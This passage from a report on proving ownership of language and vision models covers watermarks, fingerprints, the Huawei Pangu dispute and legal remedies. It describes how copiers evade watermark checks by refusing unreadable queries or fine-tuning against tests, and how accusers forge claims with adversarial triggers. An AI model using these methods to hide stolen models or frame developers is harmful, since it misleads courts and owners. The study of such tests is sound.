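4. The judge measures how closely the answer matches the original sentence and calls the model a copy if the score is above a threshold. Each dispute uses a different sentence.

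Xiong and colleagues tested the scheme on 12 language models with up to 13 billion weights and against more than ten attacks, including making the model forget a leaked query and rewording its answers. The scheme identified the marked model every time, while the success rate of older methods fell as low as 0%. Guessed keys never triggered the mark, even when they were almost right. The mark lowered the scores of three of four models by one to three points on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. The fourth, Mistral 7B, fell from 64% to 55%, a loss that is hard to call "minimal", as Xiong and colleagues do.

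The larger gap is that Xiong and colleagues' main experiments include thieves who rewrite answers, but none who refuse unreadable queries. iSeal's queries are code rather than language, so a thief could refuse them. Nasery and colleagues defeated all three schemes that used gibberish queries this way, with almost no effect on ordinary users, so iSeal's 100% might not hold against such a thief. A refusal would prove little, since an honest service may also reject input that makes no sense.

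Several designs from 2026 use queries closer to ordinary language.

- *ForgetMark* (2026) uses 100 short, readable questions and trains the model to forget its usual answers. The owner checks both the text of the suspect's answers and the probability it gives to the expected ones, but a hostile host can withhold probabilities.
- *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) mixes languages within a query and assumes that the host filters out abnormal input. However, its thief doesn't know what form the mark takes, whereas Nasery and colleagues' thief knows the method. The owner also checks whether the answer begins with the expected text, the strict kind of match that proved easiest to defeat.
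- *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) needs only ordinary text queries and a final label. It counts every unclear answer as a failed match, which protects innocent developers but lets a thief lower the score by answering vaguely.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) considers a thief who alters the model's weights instead of its answers. The thief knows the whole test except the owner's secret inputs, and uses other inputs to fine-tune the model to fail the test while keeping its language ability. On Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, the changes transferred poorly to the owner's 200 private inputs, where the similarity stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout. Secrecy protected the owner in this experiment, but letting owners choose inputs in secret also gives a dishonest accuser an opportunity to make a false claim.

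### How an innocent developer can fail the test

Liu and colleagues asked whether someone could claim ownership of a model they had nothing to do with. They made this harder by requiring the accuser to register the evidence with a trusted timestamp before the suspect model existed. The accuser knew nothing about that model but had data similar to what its developer used.

The false claims rely on transferable adversarial examples, which are altered pictures that independently trained classifiers get wrong in the same way. A dishonest accuser can look for such pictures and register them as a secret trigger set. An innocent model trained later will probably give the "secret" answers too.

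The statistical test for trigger sets assumes that the owner draws the labels at random. The earlier figure of 2 in 100 million for 30 matches out of 100 therefore does not hold when the accuser has searched for inputs that most models get wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues' false triggers matched an innocent CIFAR-10 classifier 94.3% of the time, so passing the threshold of 30 was practically certain. The timestamp does not show how the accuser chose the inputs, only when they fixed them.

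A judge also needs a threshold, and Liu and colleagues tried three. The most lenient is the highest score that any of several unrelated models gets on honest evidence. The strictest is the lowest score among copies of the owner's model, and the middle one is the average of the two. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the innocent developer used a different architecture and different images from the accuser's.

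| Method | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold | Innocent model's score on false evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adi and colleagues' trigger set | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled Watermarks | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark (Li and co-workers) | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Adversarial-example fingerprint (Lukas and co-workers) | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

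Every false claim passed the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice. The strictest threshold cleared the innocent developer in two rows. In one of those rows the threshold was 100%, so a thief would escape by making a stolen copy miss a single trigger.

False claims also worked against a commercial product. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and used it to claim ownership of the model behind Amazon's Rekognition face analysis service. Rekognition gave about 68% of the "secret" answers, above the strictest threshold for any of the five methods in the table (59%). Dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data, found no connection to Rekognition when used honestly, but gave a score of 99.9 out of 100 with manipulated data.

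The accuser needs little computation and can use a less accurate model than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0% accuracy beat the middle thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%. Training the ten helper models and making the triggers would take a little over three hours on one GPU.

Tests that compare two models can also make unrelated models look like copies if the accuser supplies the inputs. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such tests with pictures so easy that any competent classifier labels them correctly and with high confidence. One test, ModelDiff, measures the distance between two models' outputs. For classifiers of dog breeds, the attack reduced the distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Against another test, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the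 average of 0.095 for real copies. Comparing weights doesn't always prevent the problem. *SELF* shows that HuRef, which runs chosen text through part of the calculation, can make Qwen1.5-7B look related to Llama2-7B without any change to either model.

Liu and colleagues doubt that false claims would be as effective against models trained on rare or private data, because the accuser needs similar data. They didn't test this.

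### Who should choose the inputs

The easiest remedy is a trusted timestamp, which Adi and colleagues recommended. If two people claim the same model, the judge can use the timestamps to favour whoever registered first. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. Without one, an accuser can query the suspect model and tailor the evidence to it.

To keep the accuser from using evidence prepared in advance, a neutral party has to check or choose the test inputs. A judge could train several unrelated models, run the accuser's test on them, and reject the claim if the test identifies all of them as copies. An accuser might bring many disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

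Alternatively, the judge could generate the trigger set. This takes little work for a fingerprint, because the judge can wait for a dispute and then derive the inputs from the registered model. A watermark has to be added before release, so the judge would have to take part in the release of every model, including the great majority that nobody ever disputes. iSeal works this way, and its registration authority chooses the key and the sentences. The approach doesn't help with dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand. It also doesn't help with DAWN, because the triggers come from customers' queries.

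An innocent developer could also guard against false accusations by training a model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match with false triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' method. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unfair to put this burden on developers who have done nothing wrong.

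Shao and colleagues changed the test instead. The usual comparison asks whether two models give similar outputs on some inputs, and many easy inputs satisfy it. In a targeted fingerprint, the owner registers a signature *F*, a string of values that are each −1 or 1, and adjusts the inputs until the model's outputs spell it out. The judge calls the suspect model *M* a copy if

average over the inputs *x* of dist( *f*(*M*(*x*)), *F* ) ≤ *τ*

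where *f* converts outputs into a string of the same length, dist measures the difference between two strings, and *τ* is a small threshold. A dishonest accuser now has to find inputs that make a stranger's model spell one particular string, which is much harder than finding inputs on which all good models agree. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the test recognised every copy, cleared every independent model and stopped every false claim. The main version needs the suspect model's detailed output scores. It would presumably also be safer if the neutral party assigned the signature, so that the accuser couldn't pick one that happens to be easy to reproduce.

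Looser matching and lower thresholds catch a thief who distorts the answers, but they also let through more false claims from dishonest accusers. A neutral party that chooses the inputs and keeps them secret would help against both, but Shao and colleagues point out that the law has no mature provisions for such a body.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

The miqu, Llama3-V and Composer 2 cases each ended with an admission. Huawei made no admission in 2025, so its accusers had to rely on a measurement.

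On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open language model with 72 billion weights. It uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parallel parts. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that on 4 July an accuser using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 14B into Pangu Pro MoE.

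Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out HonestAGI's method.

1. Take the four attention matrices in each layer: query, key, value and output.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread.
3. List the results from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves for each model.
4. Rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
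5. Calculate the correlation between matching curves from the two models. It is 1 if they have the same shape and about 0 if their shapes are unrelated.

Correlations between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known origin. The curves hardly changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a Llama model, and they stayed similar when Qwen's developers upcycled one of their own models. HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

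Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation within two days. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, without continuing the training of anyone else's model. It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had marked the code properly, but VOI's *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) notes that the lab didn't name the models the code came from. The copyright notice fits this account because it is evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which doesn't require reusing Qwen's weights.

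Nobody seems to have settled the dispute publicly. Alibaba, the company with the most reason to complain, had not commented when the news reports came out. VOI couldn't establish who was behind HonestAGI, and zhangxinyue reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis was deleted from GitHub, but an archived copy remained. The author's anonymity is a reason for caution, but anyone could recalculate the figures from the two published models.

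### What a correlation of 0.927 proves

In its reported statement, Huawei disputed the conclusion but not the number. Commentators on Chinese forums argued that standard deviations aren't enough to show that one model came from another.

Their objection was reasonable, because the method reduces billions of weights to four numbers per layer, and two curves can have almost the same shape for unrelated reasons. For example, if the spread in five layers is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one model and 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 in another, the correlation is 0.99, but the models may share nothing except that the spread grows with depth.

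An ordinary significance test for a correlation doesn't help, because it calculates how likely two unrelated curves would be to reach 0.927 if the expected correlation were zero. Different models typically reached 0.3 to 0.7. We would need to know how often independently trained models exceed 0.9, and twelve models are too few to estimate this, especially as some pairs within the Qwen family also reached 0.9.

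Later tests of the same statistic disagree.

| Test | Result for HonestAGI's statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues' 150 pairs | Found 75.0% of related pairs when 1% of unrelated pairs could fail |
| LeaFBench, a benchmark of language models | Found 99.2% of related pairs when 1% of unrelated pairs could fail |
| Independently developed models in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) | Scores for what is apparently the same statistic bunched at high values |

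The LeaFBench figure comes from *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025). The statistic clearly carries some information about ancestry, so the 0.927 was a good reason to investigate. But a false alarm rate of 1% is too high for an accuser who has compared the new model with many others.

Zhang and Goldstein's own method calculates how improbable a resemblance would be if two models had started from independent random numbers. They take the two embedding tables, each with *d* columns, and calculate the rotation *U* that best turns one into the other. They then find the shuffle of columns *P* that is closest to this rotation. The trace *t* = Tr(*PU*ᵀ) measures how well the two agree, and is *d* if they agree perfectly. The probability of reaching *t* by chance is roughly at most

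*p* = *d*! × exp(−*t*²/2)

The factor *d*! accounts for the number of shuffles the search could have picked. With 1,000 columns, *t* = 100 gives a value far above 1, which is no evidence, while *t* = 500 gives about 10⁻⁵¹⁷⁰⁰. The method classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly, though Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises could still evade it.

Even such a tiny probability rules out only the possibility that the models had independent starting points. It doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related even if all they share is the random numbers they started from. To establish who copied whom, an accuser would also need release dates, training records or saved intermediate versions.

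Similar answers are weaker evidence of copying than similar weights. In the Llama3-V case, investigators helped identify the model's source by asking it to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Such distinctive knowledge is unusual, and Zhang and Goldstein note that models of different origin often answer open-ended questions almost identically. Like Chang and colleagues, *DistDNA* (2026) warns that resemblance alone doesn't prove copying, and it adds that the accused should have a way to contest the result.

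### Disputes that a lock avoids

An owner with a working lock does not need to prove ownership. A stolen copy performs badly without the key even if the theft is disputed, and no judge has to set a threshold for proof. But locks can wrongly refuse authorised users, for example when image compression ruins a credential. The owner can fix this by issuing a new credential, whereas a false accusation of theft can damage an innocent developer's reputation even if a judge later rejects it.

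An owner who also uses a model's lock as proof of ownership can still face a dispute. Chen and colleagues forged passports that unlock a model, and Liu and colleagues point out that a forger could present one as evidence of ownership. A timestamp on the genuine passport should settle that dispute, but the forged passport would still unlock the model.

Verification has the advantage that a thief can't be sure an attack on it has worked. A thief who breaks a lock sees the model's accuracy return, but one who tries to hide a watermark doesn't know the owner's secret queries, and the owner may need only a handful of them to succeed.

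A lock would not have prevented the Pangu dispute, because Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B for anyone to download and run.

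## What an owner can do once misuse is proved

An owner who has proved that a model is a copy can sue, settle, close the copier's account, accuse the copier in public or ask a government for help. The outcome in court depends partly on what the owner did before the misuse, so a defence that failed to prevent it can still help the owner win.

### Secrecy as part of the claim

Trade secret law is a good fit for weights that a developer keeps to itself. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has almost the same requirement of "reasonable steps" to keep the information secret. An owner who left the weights on an open server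 would probably have no trade secret claim, even if every bit of a watermark matched.

Access control is therefore part of the claim. Neither law specifies a technique. For a model on the owner's own servers, passwords, encrypted storage and confidentiality agreements would probably be enough. A model lock matters more when customers receive the model file, because little else keeps the weights secret. A watermark hides nothing, so a court is unlikely to count it as a secrecy measure, though a user-specific watermark gives each customer a reason to guard the file.

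European law also allows for reactive defences. According to the directive's preamble, owners are expected to monitor the use of their secrets as well as guard them, which is partly why they have a limited time to sue. National law determines when that period starts, so in some countries an owner who never looks for copies might run out of time to sue.

The owner of a locked model also needs a licence that forbids reverse engineering. Under US trade secret law, improper means of getting a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering. In the EU, people may take apart and test a product they lawfully possess unless they are under a valid duty not to. Without that licence term, a customer who works out the model's true weights may have done nothing unlawful.

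An owner who publishes a model's weights gives up secrecy, so Alibaba could not have claimed Qwen 2.5 14B as a trade secret, however closely Huawei's model resembled it. In China, a developer of open weights could instead try arguing unfair competition, which a court found in a case about speech data. According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing Communist Party committee's office for the rule of law, a company recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 of them under an open licence. A second company then offered those 200 hours on its own website. The court found neither copyright nor a trade secret in the recordings, but held that ignoring the licence was unfair competition. It awarded 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs.

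A leak can permanently destroy the secret. Under the EU directive, a court should not enforce a ban on someone using information that became public through no fault of their own. After an anonymous upload like that of miqu, the owner could pursue the person who leaked the file, but probably not everyone who downloaded it later.

### Breaking the lock as an offence of its own

US law also bans circumventing certain access controls, whatever the person does afterwards. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, covers technological measures that "effectively control[] access to a work". A measure does this if, in normal operation, it requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work and bypassing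 or disabling the measure.

Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight and needs a master key, fits this description well. But the ban covers only copyrighted works, and it is doubtful that weights qualify. An owner might get round this by encrypting the weights together with the software that runs them, since software written by people can be copyrighted. A court could still decide that the thief wanted only the weights.

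This part of the law is harder to apply to locks that leave the model file unencrypted. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* stresses that it protects controls on access to a work, not controls on copying it. With HPNN, passport layers and the device-bound patch, anyone who has the file can read the weights, and the lock only makes the model perform badly. The owner would have to argue that "access" means getting a working model. Encrypting the file is therefore legally safer, even if another lock is harder to break.

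Judges have so far refused to settle such questions without evidence about how the measure works. The recent cases are against AI companies. Internet Cases reports that in April 2026 a New York court let Sony Music proceed with a claim that Uncharted Labs had circumvented YouTube's controls. *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that in August record companies won permission to add a similar claim against the music generator Suno. The judge wrote that a final decision would need a fuller factual record on the measure and the tools used against it. The owner of a locked model should therefore expect to explain in court how the lock works.

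The owner may also have to show harm. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 ruling that dismissed a related claim against OpenAI because the plaintiffs had shown no actual adverse effects. They argue that the same reasoning applies to a claim based on unauthorised access alone. This requirement could defeat an owner who knows only that somebody opened the file, but would probably not stop one whose thief sells the unlocked model.

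Section 1201 also bans selling or distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, which could help an owner act against someone who publishes an unlocking program. It has exceptions for some work on interoperability, encryption research and authorised security testing. The ban on circumventing access controls does not cover removing a watermark, because a watermark does not control access.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

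US copyright requires a human author, and a training algorithm sets a model's weights, so the weights may not qualify. The argument for copyright is that people choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, and that a computer uses the weights much as it uses a program. The argument against it looks stronger, because choosing the inputs to a calculation is not the same as writing its result.

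Practitioners mostly look beyond copyright to protect model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) assigns code to copyright and weights to trade secrets. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that weights fit neither well, which leaves contracts as the last real defence. In the United States, copyright would also conflict with secrecy, because an owner must register a work before suing and at least part of the copy deposited with the application becomes public, as Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* explains.

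Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it learned from. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report that a Munich court found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. US courts have not decided the point, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where a user can easily extract the work. Finding a copy would not give the developer a right in the weights, because the lyrics and pictures belong to other people.

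### Training on a model's answers

Copyright offers an owner even less help against distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that if a model's answers have no human author, training on them infringes no copyright under traditional doctrine. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the law blog IPKat, adds that even if an answer is original enough for copyright, the provider has usually transferred its rights to the user. A patent claim would probably require proof about the student model's internal design, not just its behaviour.

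Lawyers disagree more about trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that a trade-secret claim would succeed, because anybody with an account can see ordinary answers. The case would differ if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning or the probability of each token, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that they have. Hiding this material therefore protects a possible legal claim as well as the model.

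*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, is more favourable to the owner. It treats the secret as everything the model has learned, rather than any single answer, and notes that the developer chose to offer this only through a controlled service. The main precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect over 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that each quote was public, but that collecting them on a scale no human could manage might be improper.

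Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The pace also differed, since the average account in Anthropic's complaint sent no more queries than one person could. The comparison would work only if a court looked at the whole campaign. There is little case law. According to Rutgers, a suit filed in February 2025 alleged that extracting data from a generative AI was misappropriation of trade secrets. Sokhansanj mentions a recent claim based on tricking a model into revealing secrets, but the parties settled before any ruling on the merits.

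Breach of contract is simpler to show, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The account holder may be a reseller or use a false name, and a start-up that later builds on the distilled model never accepted the terms. Beck Reed Riden calls it an open question whether breaking those terms also turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation.

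Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, a more promising route. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, so breaking a service's terms is generally not enough to violate it, but getting round a ban with false accounts or borrowed credentials may be. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. If a distiller gets round a ban, the owner can therefore have a stronger claim than before the ban.

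### What a court could do with a watermark

Lederer and colleagues note that the burden of proof generally lies with the owner. The owner has to show that the suspect model derives from theirs and that the use was unauthorised. A watermark helps only with the first.

No published ruling up to late 2026 appears to have depended on an inserted watermark or a trigger set. The closest is a Chinese case that involved comparing two models. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, released an effect that turned users' faces into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later Yiruike added a similar effect to its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

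According to the Beijing casebook, experts compared the pictures and the models. The pictures shared their style, fine details and flaws. The models closely matched in structure, convolutional layer data and other technical features. These shared features were fingerprints, in this report's terms, because Douyin had not inserted them. The judge then told Yiruike to prove its claim of independent development. Yiruike said an outside developer had built the model, but it produced no adequate records of the design, training data or tuning.

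The court found unfair competition based on the opportunity to copy, the close match and the missing records together. It awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and rejected Douyin's other requests. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment in March 2025, more than four and a half years after Yiruike released its effect. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law, not copyright. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the Supreme People's Court has included a case on model weights, apparently this one, in a list meant to make rulings more consistent.

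A watermark, like Douyin's comparison, could make the accused explain where the model came from. Honest developers would then need to keep training records. According to the casebook, similarity can be legitimate when it comes from public research or lawful improvement. The strength of a match would also depend on who chose the test inputs.

In a US case, a match might matter most at the start, when a judge decides whether the complaint is plausible enough to continue. Trade secret suits can fail at that stage. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI without letting xAI amend its complaint.

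Evidence from a text watermark could also rebut a defence that Beck Reed Riden expects in distillation cases. The accused could admit to collecting the answers but say it used them only to check its own model. A model would learn the watermark from training on the watermarked text, but not from being checked against it. The test would miss a company that used the stronger model only to grade its student model's answers, because the student would never train on watermarked text.

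Presenting the evidence may reveal the secret triggers to someone on the accused's side. The EU directive lets judges limit who sees confidential material, but at least one person from each side must have full access, along with the lawyers. Confidentiality rules bind the person on the accused's side who sees the triggers.

### Remedies outside court

A licence settlement is often the best result for an owner who wants money or credit. It requires a known company with something to lose, because an anonymous uploader has no reason to negotiate. The maker of Composer 2 is such a company, though its use of Kimi turned out to be authorised.

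An owner can ban accounts quickly without going to court, but a ban can't recover answers that a distiller has already collected. A public accusation takes even less effort, but it can't force the accused to give a substantive response. Huawei denied the accusation that it had copied Qwen, and the matter seems to have ended there.

The US government has begun to offer its own measures against foreign distillation. In April, the White House promised to share information, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Uren thinks the measures are reasonable but expects them to fail because the technology is too valuable to Chinese developers. Uren also regrets that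 the plan omitted tighter controls on chip exports.

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. Sokhansanj considers sanctions better suited to punishment and foreign policy than to stopping distillation.

The US government's position on fair use weakens its case abroad. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the Justice Department told a court on 1 September that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. The two positions are legally compatible because the agencies object to fraudulent accounts and evasion, not to training itself. But if training on a novel is fair use, it is hard to argue that training on a chatbot's answers infringes copyright.

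Court judgments are also hard to enforce abroad. An American court can rule against a foreign company, but the owner may collect nothing if the company has no assets within the court's reach. European courts can block imports of goods that depend on a stolen secret and forbid the use of the secret in services, but these powers do little about a model file that anyone can download from a foreign server.

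An owner can instead sue where the copier is based. Douyin's victory suggests that this can work in China when someone has taken the weights, though both companies operated there and experts could compare the two models directly. The court ruled for Douyin because Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model. A model trained by distillation has its own parameters, so an American developer could not simply rely on that ruling against the companies it accuses of distillation.
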